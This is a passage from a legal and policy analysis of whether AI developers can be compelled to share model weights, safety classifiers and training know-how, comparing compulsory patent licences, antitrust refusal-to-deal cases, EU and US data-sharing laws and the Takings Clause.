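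If the authority later ended both permissions, a court could order the small developer to stop using the patented method. The developer would still know how the method worked, but so would anyone else who had read the patent. A court could also order the developer to delete the weights, but could not easily confirm that no copy remained. The weights might never have been public, so any remaining copy would still threaten the owner's secret.

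These differences make a patent licence a reasonable model for sharing the detection method, if its owner has patented it. A developer that expected compulsory licences could keep its next method secret rather than patent it. A law that covered only patents could therefore lead developers to publish less.

### The cost of a cheap copy

A developer can lose a lot of money by sharing a model's weights, even though a 2,000-gigabyte weights file fits on storage that costs a few hundred dollars. Suppose a developer expects $1 billion in sales from a model before a better one replaces it, and a rival with a copy takes a fifth of those sales. The developer would lose $200 million in sales and receive $14 million in royalties at the 7% rate from the Nexavar case.

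Some of that loss would be a gain for others, since the rival would earn money and customers might pay less. But the developer decides whether to train another model based on its own income. In India, the controller had found that Bayer was not meeting demand at an affordable price, so many of Natco's customers would probably not have bought from Bayer anyway. A royalty may be adequate when a licensee mainly serves new customers but far too low when it takes the owner's existing ones.

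A university with a copy of the model would take few customers from the developer, but the copy could still lose the developer money if it leaked. If there were a 1% chance that the file leaked while it was still valuable, and a leak would cost the developer half its $1 billion in sales, the expected loss would be $5 million. That figure excludes any harm to the public and the cost of guarding the file and running the model. Copying a patented method adds no comparable risk, because attackers can already read the patent.

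### What AI companies share in their patent commons

Some AI companies already license patents to each other voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech announced the Shared AI License Foundation. It had nine members at the time, including the payments company Block and the design-software company Figma, according to *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026). Each member licenses its patents to the others, non-exclusively, for use in foundation models and supporting software, including training software. Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties.

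The licence excludes hardware, user interfaces, user applications and field-specific versions of a foundation model. It would probably cover a patented way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Whether it covers a separate classifier is less clear, because the classifier might count as either supporting software or an application.

The foundation is meant to protect its members from patent lawsuits. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* reports that the foundation is concerned about patents passing to companies that make no products and earn money by suing those that do. The foundation is modeled on the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to use their patents against the Linux operating system. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) calls the foundation a patent pool, but Scherer says it isn't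 one because members pay no royalties.

Members may use each other's patented methods, but the licence does not entitle them to each other's weights, training data or unpublished know-how. By Scherer's figures, Anthropic contributes only about 0.3% of the qualifying patents, compared with 60.2% from IBM and 31.7% from Microsoft. Yet Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world, so most of its advantage probably lies outside its patents. It can therefore share its patents at little risk and gain access to far larger collections.

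OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined when the foundation was announced. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Scherer that several leading companies want to keep proprietary tools because their products are doing well. The size of the commons is also uncertain. Scherer writes that members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, while ip fray writes that the companies have acquired or filed 33,000 patents since 2019 and does not limit that figure to AI.

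Even so, the arrangement lets members build on each other's patented methods in their safety work without negotiating a price. A government could try to extend this beyond the group by requiring developers to license safety patents, but that would do little for outside researchers whose main obstacle is secrecy.

### COVID-19 vaccines and the missing know-how

The COVID-19 pandemic led to a public dispute over the limits of patent licences. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend parts of TRIPS, including protections for patents and undisclosed information, for products used against the disease. In June 2022 WTO members agreed on a much narrower measure, which made it easier for developing countries to license vaccine patents but did not require companies to teach anyone how to produce the vaccines.

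Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. This gave other manufacturers much of what a compulsory licence would have, free of charge. But Moderna did not share its production methods, so Afrigen, a South African company in a programme backed by the World Health Organization, had to work from public information. It announced a laboratory-scale version of the vaccine only in February 2022.

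Besides secrecy, shortages of materials and trained staff caused delay, and regulators would have had to approve any copy. Opponents of the waiver cited these shortages in arguing that suspending intellectual property rights would not produce more doses. Supporters could answer that help from an experienced manufacturer would have spared newcomers some trial and error, as it might have for the American chemists who struggled with German patents a century earlier.

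Some trade agreements prevent a government from demanding a patent owner's know-how when it licenses the patent. The agreement between the United States and Australia lets either country license a patent in an emergency, but a clause that Thomas quotes forbids the government to make the owner provide "undisclosed information or technical know-how". The clause does not apply to licences that remedy anticompetitive conduct.

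One proposal from the pandemic would let governments grant a compulsory licence for trade secrets along with the patent licence. The owner would have to hand over its manufacturing instructions and train the licensee's staff. The licensee would pay for this and promise to keep the information confidential. An equivalent order in AI might require a developer to teach another laboratory its safety-training method, including the settings and failed attempts that a published description leaves out.

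*Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) argues more generally for public-interest exceptions to trade-secret protection. Kilic, who has campaigned for access to medicines and digital rights, points out that patent law has established limits while trade-secret law has few. Article 39 of TRIPS protects undisclosed information from people who obtain or use it in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices". On her reading, this only requires countries to provide remedies against such conduct and does not make secrets property. A government could therefore argue that the treaty allows a compulsory licence with payment and confidentiality. But TRIPS has no equivalent of Article 31 for secrets, so there are no agreed conditions for such a licence.

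An exception would also do less than a licence. The whistle-blowing exception in the EU's trade-secrets directive, for example, could protect an employee who reveals that a developer hid a dangerous test result, but it would not require the developer to share its training method with a researcher.

Opponents object that a confidentiality promise cannot restore a secret once it has leaked. Setting a fair price would also be difficult, because few comparable sales of secrets are public. The US Constitution may also require compensation. An owner forced to teach a competitor could send its least experienced staff or leave out a useful detail, and a court might not notice.

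For AI, how much these objections matter depends on the asset. An unwilling developer could do little to make a complete weights file less useful, but a leak could be disastrous, so hosted access is better than a licence for most research. A safety-training method is usually less dangerous if it leaks, but the recipient may need weeks of the developer's help to make it work. An order to share a method would need a technical supervisor who could tell whether the developer had explained it adequately, and a payment large enough to make helping worthwhile for the developer.

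## Whether antitrust law can force access

Antitrust authorities have sometimes ordered a dominant company to hand over its secrets, which a patent licence rarely requires. In 2004, for example, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors unpublished technical information about Windows. A similar order could in principle cover model weights or a misuse classifier. But antitrust law protects competition, and most safety researchers do not compete with AI developers. American and European courts also usually let even a dominant company choose whom to supply.

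### The American freedom to refuse

Section 2 of the Sherman Act allows a company to have a monopoly but bars it from gaining or keeping one through anticompetitive conduct. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken this law by giving rival telephone companies poor access to its local network.

Judge Michelle Friedland (2026), in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.*, summarises the Supreme Court's reasons for caution about forcing companies to share. A company that has to share the source of its advantage may invest less in it, and so may rivals who expect to use it. Courts would have to set the price, quantity and other terms, which judges are poorly equipped to do. Competitors who have to negotiate with each other may also collude.

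A judge would find it hard to set the terms of access to an AI model. The judge would have to decide which version the developer must supply, how many queries it must allow and when a security concern justifies refusing access.

The Supreme Court thought antitrust law would add little because regulators already enforced Verizon's statutory duty to share its network. An AI access statute could therefore make American courts even less willing to require access under antitrust law.

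The Supreme Court has recognised one exception, in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company demanded a bigger share and ended the arrangement when the smaller one refused. When the smaller company tried to offer a similar ticket, the larger one would not sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because giving up profitable sales suggested that it was accepting a short-term loss to damage a competitor.

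Some lower courts also recognise the essential-facilities doctrine. Its usual four-part test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which a long-distance telephone company wanted to connect its calls to AT&T's local networks. The claimant must show that:

1. a monopolist controls an essential facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist has denied the competitor its use; and
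4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The Supreme Court declined in *Trinko* either to recognise the doctrine or to reject it.

### Apple's heart-rate data

In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals applied these rules to data from the Apple Watch. The court covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

AliveCor sold a feature that used the Apple Watch's heart-rate readings to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. In 2018 Apple introduced a new algorithm that measured heart rate more accurately during exercise, and stopped sharing the old algorithm's readings with outside developers. AliveCor's feature no longer worked reliably, so the company withdrew it. Apple released its own detector of irregular rhythms at about the same time. AliveCor sued, citing internal discussions in which Apple had recognised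 that changes to the old algorithm could harm competitors' features.

Judge Friedland, writing for a three-judge panel, treated AliveCor's complaint against Apple as a refusal-to-deal claim. AliveCor had not argued that the *Aspen Skiing* exception applied. Its claim also failed the essential-facilities test, because Apple's own detector did not use the old readings either and relied on a different set of measurements that Apple shared with outside developers. AliveCor objected that those measurements allowed only an inferior product. Friedland wrote that the doctrine does not entitle a competitor to whatever would help it make the best product.

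An application company that has tuned its software to one version of an AI model could be in AliveCor's position when the developer retires that version. The company would probably lose an antitrust suit if the developer's own applications ran on a newer version that anyone could buy. A developer that reserved its best model for its own applications would have a weaker defence, because competitors could not get the same model, but they would still have to prove that no other model was an adequate substitute.

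Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, who include former officials of the Federal Trade Commission, find part of the ruling troubling and would have preferred the court to follow other courts that allow an exception only when a company ends a profitable relationship. In their view, competitors can work around missing data more easily than a missing physical structure, and many successful internet companies started with little data and collected their own. They also warn that a company may never start cooperating if it fears it cannot stop.

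A developer might refuse to give outside evaluators voluntary access if a four-month pilot could become a permanent obligation. American law currently gives developers little reason to fear this. *Aspen Skiing* concerned a company that stopped cooperating with a competitor, and an evaluator such as METR does not sell a rival model.

Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor, argued in *Essential Platforms* (2021) that courts should revive the doctrine and apply it to dominant digital platforms. Erik Hovenkamp, whom Friedland cites, takes a narrower view. He compares some refusals to tying, which courts condemn more readily. In tying, a company makes customers take one product to get another. But he thinks the comparison fails when a competitor is asking for help to build something it could not build alone. A developer that asks for a rival's misuse classifier would often be asking for that kind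 of help.

### When European law requires access

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. The Court of Justice set out the main conditions for compelled supply in *Bronner* (1998), after a small Austrian newspaper publisher asked to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. A refusal breaks the law under *Bronner* only if:

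- the input is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute;
- the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asked; and
- the owner has no objective justification.

To meet this standard, the publisher had to show that a second network would not be viable even for a newspaper as large as its competitor's. Showing that its own circulation was too small to pay for one was not enough. By the same reasoning, a small AI company could not call a frontier model indispensable just because the company lacked the money to train one.

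A company seeking a licence to intellectual property must meet a further condition. In *Magill* (1995), Irish and British broadcasters had used copyright in their programme listings to stop a publisher from producing a weekly guide to every channel. The Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings because viewers wanted such a guide and nobody sold one. *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a copyrighted system for dividing Germany into areas when reporting drug sales. The court said that a company seeking a licence must intend to offer a new product for which customers have a potential demand, rather than copy what the owner already sells.

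The EU's lower court took an approach more generous to companies seeking access in 2007, when it upheld the 2004 order against Microsoft. The order required Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their server software work properly with Windows. The court accepted that a refusal could be illegal if it limited technical development, even if nobody could identify a particular new product it had blocked. The Commission had also reasoned that new work across the industry would outweigh any loss of Microsoft's incentive to innovate. Supporters of compelled access make a similar prediction about AI safety research.

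The Court of Justice went further in February 2025. The Italian company Enel X had an app for finding electric-car charging points. Google would not make the app work with Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million. Android Auto was not indispensable to the app, since drivers could still use it on their phones.

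The court ruled that Enel X did not have to prove that access was indispensable, because Google had opened Android Auto to outside apps rather than building it solely for its own use. A refusal could be an abuse if access would have made Enel X's app more attractive and the refusal could harm competition. Google could justify refusing if access was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it had to provide a way for the app to connect within a reasonable time, and could ask for an appropriate financial contribution.

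### Zapata Sevilla's strict standard after Android Auto

Zapata Sevilla published his argument for a strict standard six months before this judgment. He thinks European authorities already have the tools to deal with an AI company that unfairly cuts off its competitors, because refusing to supply an essential input is a familiar kind of abuse. He worries that the authorities might find an abuse too easily.

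He accepts that *Bronner*'s indispensability requirement may be too demanding for digital markets, where no physical or legal barrier prevents a competitor from building an alternative. He would relax it and focus on the owner's reasons for refusing access. A refusal would be illegal only if excluding competitors was the sole plausible explanation. Authorities would look for objective evidence of bad intent, such as the sacrifice of short-term profit in *Aspen Skiing*, rather than presume it.

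Inge Graef, a competition scholar whose work Zapata Sevilla discusses, argues instead that newcomers have little chance of replacing a leading company protected by switching costs and network effects, so authorities should protect competition among the businesses that depend on it. He objects that this would condemn expansion into neighbouring markets even when customers benefit.

The Android Auto judgment weakens Zapata Sevilla's position for interfaces already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic built their commercial APIs for other businesses, as Google had built Android Auto for outside apps. A company that lost access to such an API could argue that it need not show the model was indispensable. It also would not have to prove, as Zapata Sevilla's test requires, that the developer acted only to exclude it.

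His strict approach remains more plausible for assets that developers have kept to themselves, such as closed weights and internal safety tools. Because these are not platforms opened to others, a claimant would probably have to meet the *Bronner* conditions and, where intellectual property protects the asset, the additional *Magill* condition. The judgment could also give developers a reason to keep new tools internal, because opening a tool to some outsiders would make it easier for others to demand access.

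A statutory duty to give access could also change the antitrust standard. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court of Justice held that claimants need not prove indispensability when regulation already obliges a dominant company to give access. This is roughly the opposite of *Trinko*, where an existing statutory duty counted against the claim. Zapata Sevilla opposes new access rules for AI models because they would also make antitrust cases easier to win. He notes that in telecommunications, rules meant to open the market to competition were still expanding after more than 20 years.

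### Whether any developer is dominant

These European rules apply only if the developer is dominant, and the American ones require monopoly power or a realistic prospect of it. Zapata Sevilla assumes dominance to discuss what should follow from it, but says the market is too young for a firm conclusion about who holds power in it.

No AI developer dominates frontier models the way Google dominates search. Google has about 90% of searches worldwide, compared with around 5% for Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*. In contrast, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each led common rankings of AI capability at some point since 2023, and open models have followed within months on many tasks. A company whose lead may disappear with a competitor's next release cannot easily raise prices or cut off customers without losing business.

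Whether antitrust law can force access could depend on how the market is defined. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, whose research Zapata Sevilla cites, consider the most capable models a natural monopoly, because training costs are enormous and the leader has better access to data and talent. They expect more competition among less capable models. If only one model could do some kind of advanced work, a court might treat that work as a separate market. Customers could probably choose from many models for summarising documents or answering routine questions.

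Some researchers have suggested using the AI Act's list of models with systemic risk to identify developers with market power. Zapata Sevilla calls this reasonable but imperfect, and notes that it has no legal basis. Several competing developers could have models on the list, and each would have safety duties under the Act without being dominant. German law already lets the country's competition authority restrain companies of "paramount significance" without proving dominance. But that law covers only specified kinds of conduct, and he doubts that it would cover every refusal to give access to a model.

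Changes in who has the leading AI model matter more because antitrust cases are slow. More than seven years passed between Apple's change to its algorithm and the appeal court's ruling. Enel X first asked Google for access in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. An AI model that was indispensable at the start of such a case would probably be obsolete by the end.

An application company that loses access to one model can try another, but researchers who want to examine a particular model have no substitute for it. However, the test in antitrust law is whether an input is indispensable for competing, and these researchers are not trying to compete.

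### An application company, a rival and a university

Suppose a company sells a legal-research assistant built on a frontier model. The developer launches its own assistant and closes the company's account, even though the company pays $5 million a year for a service that costs $3 million to provide. In the United States, the company's best argument would rest on *Aspen Skiing*. The developer had dealt with the company voluntarily, and by stopping it gives up $2 million a year in profit, perhaps to weaken a competitor.

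The developer might answer that it needed the computing power for other customers, or that the company had broken its terms of use. The company would also have to show that the developer's power harmed competition as a whole. Wong-Ervin and colleagues describe a case that three American food companies lost on this point in February 2026. The companies used a plant-based fat substitute, and its only producer stopped selling it to them around the time the makers of David protein bars bought the producer. A New York court dismissed the food companies' claims because they had not alleged that total production of the substitute would fall, and had not defined the markets in which they and the new owner competed.

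The application company would have a better chance in the EU if the developer were dominant. It could rely on the Android Auto judgment because the developer had opened its API to outside businesses, but it would probably win access only to the service that other customers buy.

A rival developer that wants another developer's misuse classifier would have a harder case. The owner has never sold the classifier, so it has not ended a profitable relationship. Other developers release models with safeguards of their own, which suggests that the classifier is useful but not essential. *AliveCor* is a direct obstacle to such a claim, since the Ninth Circuit refused to treat data as essential merely because it would improve a competitor's product.

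In Europe, the rival might argue that the refusal limited technical development, as in the *Microsoft* case. But Microsoft's competitors needed information to make their products work with Windows, which most offices already used. A misuse classifier does not have to work with a competitor's model. The rival's case would be stronger if a regulator required a safeguard that only one company could provide, because the rival could not then lawfully sell its model without that company's help.

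A duty to share might also require the two companies to discuss how their safeguards work and when to update them, which could give them a chance to agree on other matters. The Supreme Court raised this concern about collusion in *Trinko*. Felstead's proposed antitrust relief for safety cooperation would at least leave each company free to decline to cooperate.

A university group that wants to read a model's activations has the weakest claim, although its work may benefit the public most. The essential-facilities test protects competitors, and the group doesn't sell a model or an application. A developer that closed the group's account might lose a few thousand dollars in fees, but it would not gain a market. American courts also require private claimants to have suffered the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, and a cancelled experiment, though a real loss to the group, does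 not reduce competition.

The group would face the same difficulty in Europe. The Android Auto judgment helped a business whose app might have attracted more users on Google's platform. A university could perhaps claim that secrecy holds back technical development, but it would still have to connect that harm to a market where the developer's conduct restricts competition.

An independent company that sells safety audits might have a stronger antitrust claim. If a dominant developer also sold audits and gave deep access only to its own auditors, the company could argue that the developer was using its control of the model to take over the audit market. This argument would rarely apply, because developers mostly test their own models and do not sell that testing to others. Even a successful claim would protect the auditor's business without necessarily leading to published research.

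Antitrust authorities have taken more interest in what AI companies need from others. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes two continuing EU investigations, one into Meta's restrictions on other companies' AI chatbots in WhatsApp and the other into Google's use of YouTube data to train its own models while it prevents rival developers from doing the same. A decision against Google could open a major source of training data, but the access would go to companies that compete with it in building models.

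### The American order to share search data

Once a court has found an antitrust violation, it can order a company to share what nobody could have demanded beforehand. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. Although Google's refusal to share data was not the violation, Judge Amit Mehta ordered it in September 2025 to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results, but not advertising data.

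A competitor qualifies if it meets security standards, shows a plan to compete in search and poses no risk to national security. AI companies that offer search can qualify too. Google appealed in January 2026.

The order to share data depends on Google's violation. Google's illegal contracts brought it more searches, which gave it more data to improve its results, so sharing some of that data removes part of what it gained. The 1956 Bell decree likewise made patents available to settle a case about telephone equipment markets. If an AI developer used illegal contracts to collect training data, a court might order it to share the data. The court would have more trouble justifying an order to share a misuse classifier that had nothing to do with those contracts.

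### The European order to share search data

The EU issued its order under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on designated "gatekeepers" without requiring proof that they abused their power. One of these duties is to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must do this. It did not find that Google had broken the law, and it imposed no fine.

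Google had offered a dataset since 2024, but only one company had licensed it, buying just a small sample. The table compares PPC Land's description of that offer with the terms in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare searches** | Google removed 90% to 100% of unique queries | Google must remove queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms such as full names |
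| **Age of the data** | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, and otherwise as recent as Google's own where feasible |
| **Price** | About €1.6 million to €9.9 million a quarter for the full dataset, depending on the buyer's revenue | The added cost of sharing, plus a limited return on the capital needed |
| **Length of access** | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| **AI chatbots** | Google argued that they did not qualify | They qualify if they search the web |

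Google must share what people searched for, which results they saw, where those results ranked and what people clicked on, but it does not have to share its algorithms. The Commission argues that Google will therefore retain all its incentives to innovate while competitors gain data they could not collect at a similar scale. Nobody can test this argument yet because sharing has not begun.

Companies that want the data must have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. They also need an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. These rules keep out companies that only want to resell the data, but they would also keep out almost any university group. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by certain high-risk countries.

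Under the safeguards, Google must remove account names, IP addresses and exact times, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment and may not pass it on or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks them before they receive any data, again within six months and then every year. Recipients may use the data only to improve search, and may not train general-purpose AI models on it.

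Similar terms could suit a duty to share safety tools. For example, recipients could be allowed to use a misuse classifier to protect their own service, but not to train a competing commercial model. The pricing rule would be harder to copy. Google collects search data while running a profitable business, so it would keep that income even if it could charge only for the cost of sharing. A classifier is a product that a developer deliberately sets out to build, and a fee that covered only delivery would leave the maker in the earlier three-developer example $2 million worse off.

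The Commission lets Google charge a further margin if it can show that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it, but Google can never charge this margin to small and medium-sized companies. A similar exception for safety tools could preserve the incentive to build them, but someone would have to check developers' claims about their costs.

This would require a capable regulator. The Commission sent Google 32 requests for information over almost three years, and its reasoning fills more than 300 pages. That supports the Supreme Court's view that judges are badly placed to set the terms of sharing. It also suggests that a specialised authority can set them in detail, though slowly.

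The Digital Markets Act does not yet offer a direct way to force access to frontier models because, as Zapata Sevilla notes, general-purpose AI models are not among the services it covers. It does apply to AI companies that also run a covered service, which is why a second decision in July could require Google to open features of Android, such as voice activation, to competing AI assistants.

Google challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court on 28 September. Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026) reports that the search-data duty is due to take effect in January 2027 and the Android measures in July. Google says the search data could expose people's health problems or relationships. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* raises the related possibility that a national privacy regulator would find the safeguards inadequate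 even if Google followed them exactly.

Google has also asked for temporary relief. According to Macfarlanes, public reports suggest that it wants to suspend the data-sharing duty, and the court had not ruled by 2 November. Similar requests have taken about three months, so a decision could come just before sharing is due to start. Google must show that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the court will weigh that harm against the public interest in enforcing the law.

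The only previous request to suspend a duty under the Digital Markets Act came from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the court refused it. The law firm Macfarlanes thinks Google's request may be stronger because Google cannot recall data after sharing it. A developer ordered to release its model weights could make the same argument more strongly.

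## Laws that force the sharing of secret data, and the compensation owed

For decades, laws have required American pesticide makers and European chemical companies to share safety data with competitors, without proof that the companies abused a dominant position. The EU now also requires large online platforms to open some of their data to researchers. In the United States, the Constitution limits how far such laws can go without compensation for the data's owner.

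### Pesticide studies in the United States

A company cannot sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it, which usually requires studies of its effects on people, animals and the environment. A competitor that wants to sell the same chemical would learn little by repeating those studies, so the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) lets later applicants rely on them. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies by the time it challenged these rules in court.

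Under amendments that Congress passed in 1978, a company that registers a new active ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use of the supporting data. During that time, competitors can cite the studies only with the company's permission. Afterwards, they can cite a study without permission, but they must offer to pay if the company submitted it less than 15 years ago. For example, a company that submitted a study in 2010 and registered the ingredient in 2012 would have exclusive use until 2022 and a right to payment until 2025. After that, competitors could cite the study for free.

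The EPA can register the competitor's product before the two companies have agreed on a price. If they have not agreed within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. A competitor that refuses to take part can lose its registration, while a data owner that refuses loses its right to payment. Courts can overturn the arbitrator's decision only for fraud or other misconduct.

FIFRA does not specify how arbitrators should calculate the payment. In an early dispute, they ordered PPG Industries to pay its competitor Stauffer Chemical a share of Stauffer's testing costs plus a royalty on PPG's sales. The award therefore reflected both the cost of the studies and PPG's gain from them.

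The EPA already has the studies and can check them itself, so the competitor never needs to see them. The owner loses its head start but keeps much of its secrecy. A developer ordered to hand over model weights would lose both its head start and its secrecy.

Data sharing under FIFRA works because competitors sell the same chemical, so a study of one company's product also applies to another's. Two separately trained AI models may behave differently even if they score equally well on common tests, so a developer could not show that its model was safe by citing a rival's results. It could reasonably rely on those results if both companies used the same unmodified open-weight model. Otherwise, it would need the tests themselves to run on its own model.

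### Animal tests in the European Union

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, requires companies to register any substance they manufacture or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Before testing a substance, a company must ask the European Chemicals Agency whether anyone has already registered it. If an earlier registrant has the necessary results from tests on vertebrates, the newcomer must ask for them and may not repeat the tests. For other kinds of data, it may either ask the earlier registrant or produce its own.

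The companies must make every effort to agree on a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way to share the cost. Rules adopted in 2016 require owners to itemise their costs, and newcomers pay only for information they need for their own registration. The companies must also have a way to refund earlier payers when more join. If two companies have each paid €45,000 towards a €90,000 test and a third joins, the third would pay €30,000 and the others would each get €15,000 back.

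If the talks fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to the agency. The agency can let the newcomer refer to the animal tests once it has paid a share of the cost. The owner can sue for its share in a national court. Companies can use study summaries for free starting 12 years after they are submitted.

Most AI evaluations require only computing power and staff time, so the strong argument for forbidding repeated tests to spare animals does not apply to them. A closer comparison to animal testing would be a trial of whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Such trials are slow and expensive, and repeating them could spread the skills they are meant to measure.

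Researchers do not appear to have isolated the effect of either law's sharing rules on research spending. This would be difficult because a fall in spending could have several causes. REACH introduced testing requirements and cost sharing together, and Congress changed the rules on pesticide testing, exclusivity and payment over the same period.

Both laws also cover studies that companies must produce anyway. A pesticide maker that doesn't want to share its toxicity tests can avoid doing them only by giving up the product. But an AI developer can stop work on a new misuse classifier and keep selling its model, because no law requires the classifier. Forced sharing would therefore discourage safety work less if regulators also required that work.

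### Platform data for European researchers

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), vetted researchers can obtain confidential data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can use the data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, and what the companies do about them. The detailed rules for this access took effect on 29 October 2025.

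A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a digital services coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides, and for many large American platforms that country is Ireland. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application must show that the study needs the data and that the researcher can protect it.

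The coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it. Article 40 gives the platform no right to charge for the data.

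This procedure would have settled some of what Apollo and OpenAI argued about in 2026. OpenAI could have objected to a request on security grounds, but a regulator would have made the final decision. However, the DSA would not normally cover that dispute, because it applies to large online services and their effects on the public, not to models in training.

Little evidence has been published yet on how many vetted researchers have received data. The procedure is slow because the coordinator can take 80 working days (16 weeks) to decide. A researcher who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 just for that decision.

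More is known about a separate duty in Article 40 to give researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. On 5 December it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers and for two other breaches of the DSA, which concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising database. X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, and the Commission found that X's application process created unnecessary barriers. X has challenged the decision in court.

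The decision shows that the Commission will punish a company for obstructing researchers. The data was public, so it is still unclear how a regulator would handle a dispute over trade secrets. There also seems to be no evidence on whether Article 40 has changed platforms' research spending. A large effect is unlikely, because platforms collect most of the data in the course of their business anyway, as Google does with its search data.

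### How a promise of confidentiality decided *Monsanto*

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Monsanto argued that the EPA took its property by using its pesticide studies to approve competitors' products and by disclosing some of the data to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the clause. It then divided Monsanto's studies by when the company had submitted them.

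Before 22 October 1972, FIFRA contained no promise that the EPA would keep the studies confidential or refrain from using them for other applications. Monsanto pointed to a general law that made it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without authorisation, but the Court held that this law was not a promise about how the EPA could use the data. The EPA's use or disclosure of studies submitted before that date was therefore not a taking.

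From that date until 30 September 1978, companies could mark information as a trade secret, and the law barred the EPA from disclosing it or using it for a competitor without consent. Monsanto paid for its studies relying on that guarantee. If the EPA later broke the guarantee, the government would be taking Monsanto's property and would owe compensation.

The rules changed again on 1 October 1978, when the ten-year period of exclusive use and the system of payments took effect. Companies that submitted studies after that date knew how the EPA could use them. The Court held that these companies had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, so there was no taking.

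The outcome depended on what the government had led Monsanto to expect when the company submitted a study, though a study could be equally valuable to competitors in all three periods.

The Court left FIFRA in force and told Monsanto to go to arbitration first, then sue the government for any remaining loss. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, overstates the ruling by writing that the Court struck down part of the law. Because of this ruling, Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, recommends that AI disclosure laws include an arbitration procedure. A court is then less likely to strike down the whole law or second-guess the amount of compensation.

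A government that wants to share AI safety tools later should therefore be careful about what it promises now. Hattingh worries that unlimited exemptions for trade secrets, like the one in California's SB 53, will lead developers to expect permanent secrecy, making stricter laws harder to defend. He would allow disclosure when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and would let the state challenge redactions.

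The simplest way for a government to avoid breaking a promise of secrecy is not to make one. But a developer that expects the government to pass on its secrets will try to hand over as little as possible. Lawyers also disagree about how well this approach protects the government. Musser notes that some scholars think a company has no claim if the law never promised secrecy. Others argue that the government cannot make a company surrender its property rights in return for a licence.

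### When forced sharing is a taking

Courts usually judge whether a regulation takes property by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case about building above a railway station:

- how much economic harm the owner suffers;
- how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably based its investment; and
- whether the rule resembles an ordinary regulation or a seizure of property.

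Some actions are "per se" takings, for which the government must pay without a court weighing any factors. If it seizes land to build a road, for example, it must pay no matter how useful the road is.

According to Musser, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report their ingredients so that the state could publish them when this might reduce health risks. The law had no procedure for paying the companies. Two of the three judges ruled against the state, for different reasons. One thought that publication was a per se taking because it destroyed a secret's entire value. The other applied the *Penn Central* factors and reached the same result.

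A law that made a developer give its weights to a rival would probably be easier to challenge as a taking than a law that made it publish a summary. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government committed a per se taking when it made raisin growers give up part of their crop. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that California had done the same by letting union organisers enter farms, because this took away the owners' right to exclude others. A developer could argue that its weights are valuable because it has the right to exclude others from them, and that the law would transfer this right to a competitor.

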